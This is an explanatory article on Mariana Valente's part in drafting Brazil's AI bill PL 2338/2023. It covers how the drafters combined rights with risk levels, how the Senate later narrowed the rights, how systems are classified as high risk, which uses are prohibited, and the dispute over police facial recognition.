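# Mariana Valente on combining rights and risk levels in Brazil's AI law

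## Mariana Valente and the making of Brazil's AI bill

Mariana Valente is a law scholar who helped draft Brazil's main bill on artificial intelligence, PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, or bill). She is an assistant professor at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland and an associate director of InternetLab, a research centre on law and technology in São Paulo that she co-founded. Her subjects include the regulation of digital platforms and AI, gender violence, intellectual property and data justice, according to *Prof. Mariana Valente*, her speaker biography for the St. Gallen Symposium. *Mariana Valente*, her profile at the university's ILE-HSG institute, also lists fundamental rights and hate speech. According to the profile, she received her doctorate from the University of São Paulo in 2018 and sat on TikTok's Trust and Safety Council for Brazil in 2021 and 2022. Her book *Online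 Misogyny in Brazil* appeared in Portuguese in 2023 and in English in 2026.

The bill's drafters combined two ways of regulating AI, one based on rights and the other on levels of risk. A rights-based law sets out what people affected by an AI system can demand. For example, if a bank's software refuses someone a loan, that person can ask the bank for the reasons. They have this right because the decision affected them, regardless of how dangerous the software is considered in general.

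A risk-based law starts from the system and its purpose, and places heavier duties on those who build or use systems that could do more harm. Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, legal adviser to the technology manufacturers' association P&D Brasil, gave an example at a Senate hearing in April 2022, transcribed in the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). He said that a driverless vehicle sowing seed on a farm poses a very different risk from a driverless car on a public street. A law that placed the same burden on both could make a harmless machine too expensive to use.

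A rights-based approach relies on affected people to make claims, while a risk-based approach requires companies and public bodies to act before anyone complains.

Valente's fullest public discussion of combining rights and risk levels was an interview at New York University on 25 May 2023. Marina Garrote, a student at the university's law school, wrote it up that September in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*. By Garrote's account, the drafters took the idea of grading duties by risk from the European Union and combined it with a Brazilian tradition of basing regulation on individual and collective rights. The bill's rights apply to every AI system, whatever its level of risk. Garrote quotes Valente only once, on Brazil's "very strong tradition of creative legislation for regulating technologies". The explanation of the bill is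 in Garrote's words, so not all of it can be attributed to Valente.

### Bill 21/20

Brazilians had some protection against harmful AI before Congress took up the subject, because consumer law, data protection law and the Marco Civil da Internet, a 2014 statute on civil rights online, already applied to some uses of it. Garrote cites a case that the consumer organisation IDEC won against ViaQuatro, which runs a line of the São Paulo metro. ViaQuatro had collected passengers' biometric data for advertising without their informed consent, and had to pay R$500,000.

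In September 2021 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed Bill 21/20, an AI-specific bill by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck. The bill made regulation the exception. Each sector's regulator would oversee AI in its own field, so the health agency, for example, would oversee medical uses. The bill set no specific duties or sanctions for companies, and it gave the government guidelines for promoting AI. The researcher Maria Luciano writes in *Building trust through civil engagement in data and AI* that the Chamber spent only a few weeks on the bill and held no public hearings.

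Much of the criticism was that people might lose rights they already had. *Promoting irresponsible AI*, a Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung commentary written when the Senate was due to vote, objects mainly to the liability rule. Anyone harmed by an AI system would have had to prove that a particular party in its development or operation had made a mistake and had acted with intent or negligence. Someone wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error would have struggled to prove either. Brazilian law often does not require such proof from victims, especially when a product or service poses a high risk to their rights.

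The same commentary makes two further comparisons between the bill and the data protection law. The law forbids processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discrimination, whereas Bill 21/20 asked only that developers and operators mitigate the possibility of such discrimination. The law also lets people ask about automated processing whenever it may affect their interests, but the bill required transparency only where the risk to fundamental rights was high. The bill's ten articles mentioned the risk-based approach as a recommendation. The commentary is an opinion piece by opponents of the bill, but its objections rest on particular provisions. They explain why a fuller list of duties for companies would not by itself have satisfied the critics, who also wanted rights that individuals could enforce.

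The bill had defenders. Deputies had praised AI as a tool for efficiency and innovation. Even Laura Schertel Mendes, the law professor who went on to oversee the replacement text, later called the Chamber's initiative valuable and pioneering, and said it had brought internationally recognised principles into the debate.

### The Commission of Jurists

The Senate did not vote on Bill 21/20. On 17 February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a Commission of Jurists to write a substitute for that bill and two others, from 2019 and 2021. Garrote dates the Commission to April, when the hearings began, but according to the Senate's minutes it was set up on the February date and held its first regular meeting on 30 March. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the eighteen-member Commission, and Mendes was its rapporteur, the member in charge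 of the report.

The Commission began by gathering outside views. In the minutes of its closing session, the Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Cueva lists twelve panels over four days in April and May 2022, 102 written submissions from companies, public bodies, academics, civil society and individuals, and a two-day international seminar in June. Mendes put the number of experts at the hearings above fifty, while Luciano put it at sixty. The members had 120 days for the whole task and obtained another 120 in July.

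After the hearings the Commission split into five subgroups, each of which studied one topic and proposed chapters. The topics were:

- concepts, foundations and principles;
- rights and governance rules;
- risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment;
- measures to encourage innovation;
- supervision and enforcement.

Mendes presented the outcome on 1 December 2022, and the Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) reproduces her speech. She described three pillars: a list of rights for affected people, a grading of systems by risk, and governance measures for the companies and public bodies responsible. The rights and the grading were thus separate parts of the design from the start. Mendes said that being affected by a system was enough to give a person rights.

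The drafters made two other choices in response to the dispute over Bill 21/20. They provided for a competent authority, designated by the executive, instead of purely sectoral oversight. Mendes explained that someone had to receive the impact reports, update the list of high-risk uses and check compliance. The drafters also reversed the rule on liability. Suppliers and operators of high-risk or prohibited systems would be liable for damage without proof of fault, each according to their part in it. For all other systems, the law would presume fault, and the company or public body would bear the burden of proof rather than the victim.

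The drafters called these parties "suppliers" and "operators". They avoided calling an organisation that deploys AI a "user" because, as Mendes noted, Brazilians understand "user" to mean the consumer at the end of the chain. The distinction matters in a bill about affected people, since someone ranked by an algorithm for a job or a benefit may never have used it.

Juliano Maranhão, another member, told the same meeting that the members had limited the draft to relations between suppliers, operators, users and the people affected. They left AI's effects on employment and the environment, and public investment in AI, to later policy.

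The Commission approved the report on 1 December without dissent and delivered it to the Senate on 6 December. The report was more than 900 pages long and included a draft law of just over forty articles. Danilo Doneda, a data protection scholar whom several colleagues credited as an inspiration for the project, died between the two meetings.

### Valente's part in the draft

According to the Senate's records, Valente was one of the eighteen members and coordinated one of the five subgroups, alongside Doneda, Miriam Wimmer, Clara Iglesias Keller and Bruno Bioni. On 29 April 2022, she and Victor Marcel Pinheiro also moderated the fourth hearing panel, on the economic and social context of AI and its benefits.

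When Mendes thanked the five coordinators on 1 December, she said their work had been especially intense because they had produced several chapters of the draft. It is harder to establish which chapters came from Valente's subgroup, because both sets of minutes list the coordinators' names and the subgroups' topics separately, without matching them.

The panel that Valente moderated consisted mostly of business speakers. They came from an association of online service companies, a services industry institute, a large private hospital and P&D Brasil, and were joined by one academic specialist in copyright. Camargo, who gave the example of the farm vehicle, argued that both regulation and liability should follow the risk of each specific purpose. He asked for a central body to set basic rules and coordinate the sectoral regulators, and said that innovation and fundamental rights were compatible.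 Samanta Oliveira, speaking for the online service companies, also wanted the law to judge AI by its use in context. The risk-based half of the eventual bill therefore had industry support at the hearings, but that left open how heavy the duties should be.

Valente said little that day. She told the participants that the session was meant to gather expert evidence on the effects of AI to inform the future law, then handed over to the speakers. This was typical of the Commission. Cueva remarked at the closing session that members had voiced their opinions intensely in internal meetings but very little in public ones. The transcripts are therefore more useful for following the process than for learning which members argued for what.

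Valente's role in the rules on the state's use of AI, for example, is unclear. Garrote's essay on the interview discusses the extra obligations for public bodies but does not credit them to Valente. Mendes reported "a great debate" in the Commission over whether the public sector needed its own chapter. The members settled on a single provision because they reasoned that the ordinary high-risk rules would also bind the state. Under that provision, public bodies planning to use high-risk systems would have to consult the public beforehand, log who accessed a system, make explanation and human review easy to obtain, and publish their assessments. The minutes do not show which side Valente took.

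Valente can fairly be credited with a share in the report as a whole. Mendes insisted that it was a collective work, not her own, and that the members had agreed on the text unanimously. As a member of the Commission, Valente therefore supported the combination of rights and risk, and she discussed it again in the interview five months later. Nothing in the Senate's minutes shows that she originated it.

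### Who was missing from the Commission

Civil society organisations welcomed the Commission as a victory over the hurried procedure in the Chamber, but then criticised its membership for lacking racial and regional diversity and said it needed people from disciplines other than law. Garrote connects this criticism to the unequal effects of AI in Brazil. She writes that more than 90% of the people police had arrested with the help of facial recognition were Black, and that an algorithm used to assess claims for emergency aid during the pandemic rejected many vulnerable people because of incorrect data. The Böll commentary gives a similar arrest figure, but only for arrests in 2019 where skin colour was recorded.

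Luciano notes that the Senate's internal rules allow only people with legal training on a commission of this kind, which explains one target of the criticism, the absence of engineers and social scientists. The rules don't explain the commission's racial and regional make-up, because the Senate's president chooses the members and need not give reasons.

Luciano presents the hearings and the written consultation as the Commission's response. They did widen the range of voices. The programme for 29 April alone included Mariah Rafaela Silva of O Panóptico, a project on facial recognition, and the data scientist Joamila Brito of the PretaLab network. The sixty speakers came from different regions and fields, and many were new to the legal debate on AI. But each witness had only fifteen minutes, and the drafting was left to the Commission's members. Mendes said in December that the Commission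 had paid close attention throughout to structural racism and discrimination in Brazil. That is evidence of the Commission's concerns, but it does not answer the objection to its composition.

### From the Senate to the Chamber

Pacheco introduced the Commission's draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023, the month of Valente's interview. In August the Senate created a temporary committee to examine it together with the other AI proposals pending in the Senate. The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The amended version differs from the original, which Valente helped write, because it contains later decisions by politicians.

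On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote on the bill that week (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro had not finished his report on the bill, other business was blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. Agreement between the houses matters because any change by the deputies would send the bill back to the Senate. By mid-July Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*).

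The elections brought no visible change. On 17 November Motta postponed a vote on regulating "big techs", but that measure was PL 4675/2025, a separate government bill on competition and transparency, according to Bahia Notícias' *Motta adiou a votação de projeto do governo*. On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of concentrated voting before the summer recess. The budget is the only priority he names in the Câmara dos Deputados' own report of the plan, *Câmara fará esforço concentrado nas três semanas que antecedem o recesso*. By then there was no sign of a date for the AI bill.

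## The case for rights that do not depend on risk

The Commission's draft gave people affected by AI the same set of rights whether or not the law classed the system as dangerous. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Brazilian law already protects people through rights that individuals and groups can enforce.
2. The harms of AI fall unequally, along existing lines of race, gender, income and region.
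3. A system that poses little danger in general can still wrong a particular person.
4. People should therefore have some rights against every AI system.

Most of this comes from Garrote's essay for the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, but she does not join the steps into one argument. She traces the universal rights to Brazil's legal tradition, and she mentions unequal harms when explaining why critics wanted a more diverse Commission. She never states the point about low-risk systems, although the conclusion depends on it.

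In the interview transcript in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Adelmant, 2023), Valente asks what specific responsibility public bodies should bear when they use such technologies. One of the interviewers also recalls Valente describing a role in the Commission's work on the public sector, though the Senate's minutes do not show this. That recollection connects Valente to the rules for public bodies, but not to any particular provision.

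Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta (2024), in a journal article also called *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, list rights that Brazilians gained under the 2018 data protection law. Brazilians can oppose abusive uses of their data, ask for an explanation of automated decisions and move their data between services. None of these rights depends on the technology's risk level. This legal tradition explains why the drafters thought in terms of rights, but it doesn't show that Brazilians needed new ones.

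Figueira and colleagues argue that AI rules should start from Brazil's history of slavery and colonisation. They criticise the "myth of racial democracy", the belief that Brazil has no racism, because people who hold it will not look for racism in software. Their remedy combines fundamental rights with strict duties that companies must meet in advance. Their argument about unequal harm therefore supports both the bill's rights and its risk-based duties. A legislator who accepted this argument could also respond by adding more systems to the high-risk list.

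The case for universal rights depends on the claim about low-risk systems. Lawmakers assign a risk level to a type of use before any particular decision is made. Suppose a social network's software closes an account because it mistakes the owner for a bot. Neither version of the bill lists this use as high risk, and most users will never have a problem with it. But a person who loses years of messages and contacts still has a reason to ask what happened and to want the mistake corrected.

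### The rights in the two texts

Campos Thomaz Advogados' *Bill of Law No. 2.338/23* (2023) is an English translation of the bill's original text. The Senate text, now before Brazil's National Congress, keeps all six main rights but limits three of them to high-risk systems.

| Right | Original text (May 2023) | Senate text (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Every system, before the person contracts for it or uses it (Art. 7) | Every system, except those used only for cybersecurity and cyberdefence (Art. 5) |
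| Explanation | Every system, within 15 days of a request (Art. 8) | High-risk systems, within a "reasonable" period (Arts. 6 and 7) |
| Contestation | Every system, if the decision has relevant legal effects or a significant impact (Art. 9) | High-risk systems (Art. 6) |
| Human review | Every system, on the same condition, unless review is impossible (Art. 10) | High-risk systems, considering context, risk and the state of the art (Art. 6) |
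| Non-discrimination | Every system (Art. 12) | Every system (Art. 5) |
| Privacy and data protection | Every system (Art. 5) | Every system (Art. 5) |

Under the original text, any affected person could invoke these rights against the supplier or operator of a system. Article 6 allowed individual and collective claims before administrative bodies and in court. A person could also petition the competent authority if an operator had not resolved their complaint. The Senate text keeps individual and collective claims and gives the rights to affected groups as well as to persons.

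The right to prior information fits customers better than other affected people, because it applies before someone contracts for a system or uses it. A job applicant ranked by an employer's software may never contract for the software or use it. Article 7 partly addresses this by requiring notice to anyone exposed to a system that detects emotions or sorts people by their bodily features.

The explanation had to be free and in language the person could understand. It had to cover the data and their source, the criteria and, where appropriate, how much weight each had in the person's case. The operator could extend the 15-day deadline once, by another 15 days. The person did not have to show that the decision mattered much, so Article 8 would in principle have let someone demand an explanation for a film recommendation.

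The rights to contest a decision and to have a human review it applied at every risk level, but they depended on how the decision affected the person. Someone contesting a decision could have inaccurate or outdated data corrected, or object that the system relied on statistically unreliable methods. If human review was impossible, the operator had to reanalyse the case by other means, consider the person's arguments and repair any damage. For decisions that were hard to reverse or put life at risk, Article 11 required a human to make the final determination even if nobody asked.

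The Senate text keeps the right to non-discrimination for every system but changes the definition of indirect discrimination. The original text treated a seemingly neutral rule that puts a group at a disadvantage as discrimination unless the rule had a reasonable and legitimate justification. The Senate text does so only if the rule is abusive or unlawful, which seems to require claimants to prove more.

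### Emergency aid, Bolsa Família and ViaQuatro

Valente had studied an automated decision system before joining the Commission. She and three InternetLab colleagues wrote a report on Brazil's pandemic cash aid, *Emergency Aid in Brazil* (Tavares, Fonteles and colleagues, 2022). From April 2020 the programme paid R$600 a month to people on low incomes without formal jobs, and R$1,200 to mothers raising children alone. Dataprev, a state technology company, compared applicants' details with government databases, and its system granted or refused the aid without a human decision.

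Some of the records were wrong or out of date. Government systems showed jobs that people no longer held, and the national register of low-income families did not always reflect changes in a household. Some single mothers could not get the double payment because a former partner had already claimed it using the child's details. Congress later gave the mother's claim priority.

Applicants had ten days to dispute a refusal. The website listed the criteria they had failed and offered a button to contest the result. The following month, Dataprev compared updated versions of the databases, but applicants could not add information of their own. They had to go to court if they wanted a person to look at the case. Applicants already received a basic explanation, but they lacked a way to present corrected facts to someone with the power to change the decision.

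The report also gives evidence in the programme's favour. Automation helped it reach tens of millions of people quickly, and research suggests that the first rounds raised the incomes of the poorest. The programme made errors in applicants' favour as well as against them, and federal auditors found that 7.3 million people had received money without meeting the legal requirements. Tavares and colleagues object that the auditors concentrated on overpayments and gave too little attention to whether the aid reached workers in need.

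The findings on unequal harm are strong for income, gender and region. Twenty per cent of Brazilians had never used the internet, and 51% of rural households had access in 2019, compared with 75% in cities. Indigenous applicants often had to travel from their villages to fix their tax registration. But the government had no data on the race of recipients, so the case cannot show whether Black applicants suffered more wrongful refusals.

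Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, the Chile-based digital rights organisation that had directed the study, brought this research to the Commission. According to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Venturini told the hearing on 12 May that the lack of an administrative appeal had overloaded the courts. She also asked the members to reconsider how the bills defined AI, because automated public systems could threaten rights even without machine learning.

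The same problem of definition affects the emergency aid case. Tavares and colleagues describe an algorithm that matched records against legal criteria, not a model that learned from data. The original text defined AI as a system that infers how to achieve objectives through machine learning or through "logic and knowledge representation". A court might have applied the second part to Dataprev's system. The Senate text drops the list of techniques but still requires the system to infer how to produce its results. A government lawyer could argue that comparing databases by fixed rules is not inference. In that case, the bill's rights might not apply to the best-documented Brazilian example of the harm they are meant to address.

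Valente makes a similar distinction for Bolsa Família, the country's main cash-transfer programme. Its selection process is also automated, but in Adelmant's transcript Valente says that "we did not see AI being employed" there, and that this could change in the very near future. Bolsa Família is therefore evidence of what can go wrong when a state makes poor families depend on databases, and a reason to prepare for AI.

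ViaQuatro, a private metro operator, had to pay R$500,000 over biometric data it collected for advertising. According to Garrote, the consumer organisation IDEC won the case under consumer law, so its claim did not depend on whether the technology counted as AI. The case shows the value of collective claims, as few passengers would have sued alone over an advertisement. It also gives opponents of new rights an argument, because IDEC won without such rights.

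### Extra duties for public bodies

In the emergency aid case, the state controlled both the money and the records. Article 21 of the original text placed further duties on public bodies that used high-risk systems. They had to consult the public, log access and provide human review. The data they used had to be accurate, up to date, representative of the people affected and tested for discriminatory bias. They also had to publish preliminary risk assessments for all their AI systems, whatever the risk level, and stop using a high-risk system if they could not substantially reduce its risks.

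Garrote writes that the bill included "a ban on the treatment of racial information", but the provision is narrower. It appears in a paragraph on the government's use of biometric systems and prohibits processing data on race, colour or ethnicity "unless expressly provided for by law". A public body that may not process racial data will find it hard to check whether its system makes more mistakes about Black people.

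The Senate text removes the ban and requires an impact assessment before public bodies use biometric identification. It still requires public bodies to log access, provide human explanation and review, and stop using systems whose risks cannot be reduced. It no longer requires prior public consultation or accurate, up-to-date data. Public bodies need to publish preliminary assessments only for high-risk systems. The text is broader in one respect, since it extends these duties to companies that run public services.

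Losing the data requirement matters most for benefits, because accurate data could have prevented a refusal, while human review corrects a bad record after a family has already gone without money.

### A family refused a benefit

Suppose a mother of two loses her job and applies for a cash benefit. An automated system that meets the bill's definition of AI finds her old job in a government database and refuses the claim.

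Under the original text, she could ask for an explanation and receive it within 15 days, or 30 if the case was complex. The explanation would have to identify the employment record, its source and the rule that led to the refusal. She could then have the record corrected and ask an official to review the decision in light of her dismissal papers. If the agency still refused, she could go to the competent authority or to court. A group could bring a collective claim if errors in the same database had affected many families. She would not have to prove that the system was high risk, although the original text did classify benefit decisions that way.

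The Senate text also lists eligibility for public assistance as high risk, so the mother would normally keep her rights to explanation, contestation and human review. She would also no longer need to show that the decision affected her significantly. But the explanation would be due only within a "reasonable" period, and the regulator would set the deadlines later, taking into account the system's complexity and the organisation's size. Her right to correct her data would come from the general data protection law, which the bill preserves, instead of from a detailed provision on contesting AI decisions.

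The agency would also have a new defence, because the Senate text does not treat a use as high risk if the AI performs only a "restricted procedural task" or is an intermediate tool that does not influence the result. The agency could argue that comparing two databases is a restricted procedural task. That argument would be weak if the comparison decided the claim by itself, as it did for emergency aid. But the mother would first have to win a dispute about classification, and she might need technical information that only the agency has.

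### Explanation and review for high-risk systems only

The split between the two sets of rights predates the final negotiations. In *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, written for the organisation Data Privacy Brasil, Zanatta and Rielli (2024) compared the November and December 2024 drafts and found that the rights chapter had not changed. They still considered the bill protective of fundamental rights and urged the Senate to pass it.

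The Senate therefore accepted only part of the argument for universal rights. Everyone keeps the rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination, but the rights that help people challenge a particular decision now depend on the system's risk level. In the social network example, the owner of the closed account could learn that the process was automated, but the bill would not let them demand reasons or a human reviewer. They might still get an explanation under the data protection law, so for low-risk systems the bill mostly leaves people with the protection they already had.

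Some limit on these rights is defensible, because a duty to explain every recommendation on request would cost small companies money and give most people little of value. Even supporters of the bill have said that rights can vary with risk. Zanatta and Rielli quote a passage about calibrating "the intensity of obligations, rights, and duties" by risk level from a 2023 study led by Bruno Bioni, one of Valente's colleagues on the Commission.

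But the original text already had a better limit, because it made contestation and review depend on a decision's effect on the person. The drafters could have applied the same condition to explanation, which would have excluded the film recommendation but still protected someone seriously harmed by a low-risk system. The Senate's test excludes the cases that justified universal rights, although it is easier for companies to apply because they can classify a system once and know their duties.

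Other bills could restore some of what the Senate removed. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on AI consumers' rights that includes human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). A right for consumers would help a bank's customer more than a family claiming a benefit. Senado Notícias also lists PL 846/2026, a proposed law on AI governance in the public sector.

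### Opaque models

An agency can easily explain a system that applies fixed rules, because it can name the rule and the record that caused the refusal. A large neural network is much harder to explain because it produces its result from millions or billions of numerical values, and its developers may be unable to say which facts about a person were decisive. Explanation is also harder when an application combines AI systems from different suppliers, because the company that deals with the customer may not know how each part works. At the hearing that Valente moderated, the industry adviser Gustavo Xavier de Camargo pointed out that one application can contain dozens of these systems (Senado Federal, *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022).

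Much of what Article 8 required does not depend on understanding how a model works internally. An operator can disclose what data it used, where they came from, how far the system determined the outcome and who can change it. That would be enough for someone with an outdated employment record, but not for someone whose data were correct and who wanted to know why the model had scored them poorly. That person could still argue under Article 9 that the method was unreliable, or ask a human to decide again.

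Zanatta and Rielli identify two limits on the rights in the Senate text. The explanation is subject to trade secrets, and the rights apply in light of "the state of the art". Operators must still take effective and proportionate measures, but the regulator will have to decide whether a company that chooses an opaque model can use that opacity to limit what it owes under these rights.

### Whether poor claimants would use the rights

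The emergency aid programme also shows how few people may reach a remedy they must seek themselves. The federal public defenders' office, which represents people who cannot pay a lawyer, covered only about 32% of municipalities and had 467 defenders for first-instance cases. It reported that the government had refused aid to more than 80 million people. By September 2020, about 76,000 lawsuits over the aid were in the federal courts. Many refusals were correct, so the gap between these figures does not show how many people were wronged, but it is far too large for individual lawsuits to have been an adequate check.

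Applicants who did sue won nearly half of the cases decided on the merits in the federal courts of six north-eastern states (6,432 of 12,923). People with strong claims were more likely to sue, so this rate cannot be applied to all refusals. The courts there opened an online service that let applicants file without a lawyer. The free administrative review that the bill proposes would further reduce the cost of challenging a refusal, though it would not help people who do not know they can ask for one.

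Collective claims can help those people. In the state of Alagoas, public defenders and prosecutors sued together over the programme's rules. The court ordered the government, its bank and Dataprev to stop refusing aid to applicants because they had held a job or earned an income in the previous three months. The judge reasoned that many people had lost their work just before the aid began. The order corrected the rule for everyone it affected, including those who had not complained. Tavares and colleagues report that the court also accepted requests for a second payment to women heading households and for checks against updated electoral records.

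## Risk levels, prohibited uses and impact assessments

The Senate text limits the rights to explanation and human review to high-risk systems, so the rules for classifying systems now determine who has those rights. Both versions of the bill divide AI uses into three levels. They prohibit excessive-risk uses, allow high-risk uses with added duties, and impose few duties on the rest.

The original text required the supplier to classify the risk level of every system before selling it or putting it into service. Under Article 13 in Campos Thomaz Advogados' translation, the supplier had to keep a record of this preliminary assessment even if the system was not classified as high risk. The competent authority could overrule the result, and suppliers faced penalties for a fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessment.

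The Senate made the preliminary assessment optional for most systems. Under Article 12 of the text from Brazil's National Congress, companies and public bodies "may" carry one out, and those that do get some advantages, such as priority in later conformity checks. Developers of general-purpose and generative AI must still carry one out (Article 29), and a sectoral regulator can ask for one in other cases.

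A company cannot avoid the high-risk duties by failing to classify its system, because the Senate text attaches them to how the system is used. The original text was weaker on this point, since the duty to study a system's impact arose when the supplier's own preliminary assessment rated it high risk. But without a classification, a regulator has no record to check, and the company may not realise that it has any duties.

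Civil society groups have asked the Chamber to make the step compulsory again. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 organisations, points out that the bill already exempts research and testing before a product's release, so the duty would not burden early development. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) adds that companies would benefit from knowing in advance whether they had to prepare a full impact assessment.

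### What counts as high risk

The original text listed fourteen high-risk uses, including safety devices in critical infrastructure, driverless vehicles, health care, education, recruitment, access to essential services, credit scoring, the courts, criminal investigation, border control and biometric identification.

The Senate text lists twelve high-risk uses, many of them with new conditions. Software that assists medical diagnosis is high-risk only when it poses a "significant risk" to people's physical and mental integrity. A system for selecting students is high-risk only if it is a determining factor in the decision. These conditions exclude harmless tools, but companies will often be the first to judge whether they apply.

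Credit scoring is no longer on the list. If software refuses a bank customer a loan, the bill would therefore give the customer no right to the bank's reasons, unless regulators added credit scoring to the list or a court accepted that credit is an "essential" private service, a category the list covers. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants credit scoring restored because biased scores can shut people out of credit, which they often need to exercise other rights. It also wants the list to include large-scale recommendation systems that aim to keep people on a platform, when these systems endanger free expression or other rights.

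Senators disagreed about whether the law should contain a list at all. At a hearing on 1 July 2024, transcribed in Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Senator Marcos Pontes, a former science minister, argued that a high-risk use may soon become low risk. He wanted the law to set principles and a committee to update the risk tables.

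The rapporteur's draft of April 2024 had already replaced the list with criteria for regulators to apply. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and allied groups objected that protection in health, education and work would then depend on future agreements. The Senate restored a list but let regulators extend it, which answers much of Pontes's concern about obsolescence.

In the original text, only the competent authority could add uses to the high-risk list, after consulting the sectoral regulator and the public. An addition had to meet at least one of nine criteria, such as large scale, effects on a vulnerable group or harm that is hard to reverse. In the Senate text, sectoral regulators decide which applications in their markets are high risk, while the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD), as the competent authority, issues general guidance and publishes the combined list. Additions must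 still meet a statutory criterion and go through public participation and a regulatory impact analysis. A company can also petition its regulator to treat a system as not high risk.

Companies dislike the uncertainty this creates. Patricia Peck, a member of the national cybersecurity committee, told the July hearing that reclassification could add new costs to a long-term investment or even make the product illegal. According to an opinion article in Brasil de Fato by the researchers Jonas Valente (not Mariana Valente) and Helena Martins, some negotiators tried in November 2024 to prevent additions to the list. They failed, but the same talks allowed a wider range of projects to qualify for simplified duties.

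### Prohibited uses

The Senate text prohibits more uses than the original, but it ties several of the bans to the purpose of the system.

| Use | Original text (Arts. 14, 15 and 17) | Senate text (Art. 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Prohibits subliminal techniques whose purpose or effect is to induce harmful behaviour | Prohibits systems intended to induce behaviour that harms health, safety or other fundamental rights |
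| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Prohibits it for specific groups, such as children or disabled people | Prohibits systems intended to exploit the vulnerabilities of any person or group in order to induce harmful behaviour |
| Universal social scoring by the state | Prohibits it if illegitimate or disproportionate | Same |
| Assessing someone's risk of offending from personality or past behaviour | High risk | Prohibits systems with this purpose |
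| Child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Prohibits systems intended to produce it, spread it or help create it |
| Autonomous weapons | No specific ban | Prohibits them, but exempts national defence |
| Remote biometric identification in public spaces | Bars continuous police use until a specific law allows it | Prohibits real-time use, with four exceptions |

The Senate also extended the bans to developing these systems; the original text covered only implementation and use. However, making the bans depend on a system's purpose is a weakness. Coalizão Direitos na Rede objects that intent is hard to prove, and that a tool able to generate child abuse images might escape the ban if its maker built it for something else.

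The ban on autonomous weapons mainly affects the police, because Article 1 exempts systems used solely for national defence. The April 2024 draft would have allowed such weapons under "meaningful human control", and the coalition warned that this could lead to their use in domestic policing.

The rules on predicting crime are inconsistent. Article 13 prohibits systems that assess someone's risk of offending from their traits or past behaviour, yet Article 14 allows administrative authorities to predict offences by profiling individuals, which it classifies as high risk. The coalition proposes to prohibit both.

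### Facial recognition in public security

The main dispute over prohibited uses concerns police cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. Garrote reports in an essay for the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice that the Commission discussed a complete ban in public spaces but chose a moratorium. Under Article 15 of the original text, the police could use continuous remote biometric identification in these spaces only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it for an individual prosecution. The use also had to serve one of three purposes: prosecuting crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, finding victims or missing people, or dealing with a crime in progress. The moratorium had no fixed end date and would have lasted until Congress passed such a law.

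Garrote does not say which members wanted the ban. Valente has no known public position on it, but approved the moratorium as part of the Commission's unanimous report.

Police use is already widespread. *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a survey by the security research centre CESeC and the federal public defenders' office (DPU), counted 337 active projects, with 81 million Brazilians potentially under surveillance. The moratorium would therefore have affected existing projects as well as new ones.

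The strongest argument for a full ban is that the cameras have to scan everyone who walks past to find one wanted person. This objection holds even if the software makes no mistakes. In their May 2024 submission, Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its allies call such scanning disproportionate by nature and say that it inhibits people from exercising their rights, including free expression and peaceful assembly. Exceptions do not remove this objection, since even a search for a missing child means scanning the whole crowd.

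The groups also cite wrongful stops and cost. In Bahia, police violently stopped a mother and son after a false match. In Sergipe, officers escorted an innocent football fan through a packed stadium, and the state later abandoned the system. Research by O Panóptico found that Bahia could have bought 1,500 ambulances with the money it spent on its project.

Supporters of police facial recognition can cite *Facial Recognition*, a study in a public security journal, which found that the capture rate for fugitives was 309 times higher with the technology than with traditional police stops. The study also concluded that the software, the databases and police deployment still needed improvement. A large advantage is unsurprising, because cameras can check thousands of faces against a wanted list while an officer stops one person at a time. But the capture rate doesn't measure the effect on everyone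 else the cameras scan.

Figures from a 2019 street festival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, show the trade-off more clearly. According to Brasil de Fato, cameras captured more than 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts, after which police served 18 warrants and arrested 15 people. More than 96% of the alerts led to no police action. Some of those matches may have been correct, since officers might have failed to find the person. A supporter of the cameras could also point out that the system flagged fewer than one face in a thousand, and that officers can catch a false alert before it leads to an arrest.

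The Senate text permits real-time identification in public spaces for:

- criminal investigations and trials, with a judge's prior authorisation, reasonable evidence against the suspect and no other way to obtain proof, except for minor offences;
- searches for victims and missing people, and serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety;
- crimes in progress that carry a custodial sentence of more than two years, if police notify a judge immediately;
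- recapturing escaped defendants and enforcing arrest warrants and other court-ordered restrictions.

The exception for arrest warrants undoes much of the ban, because finding people with outstanding warrants is a common reason for installing the cameras. Police could continue using them for this purpose without the specific federal law that the original text required. The ban also doesn't cover searches of recorded footage, because it applies only to real-time use.

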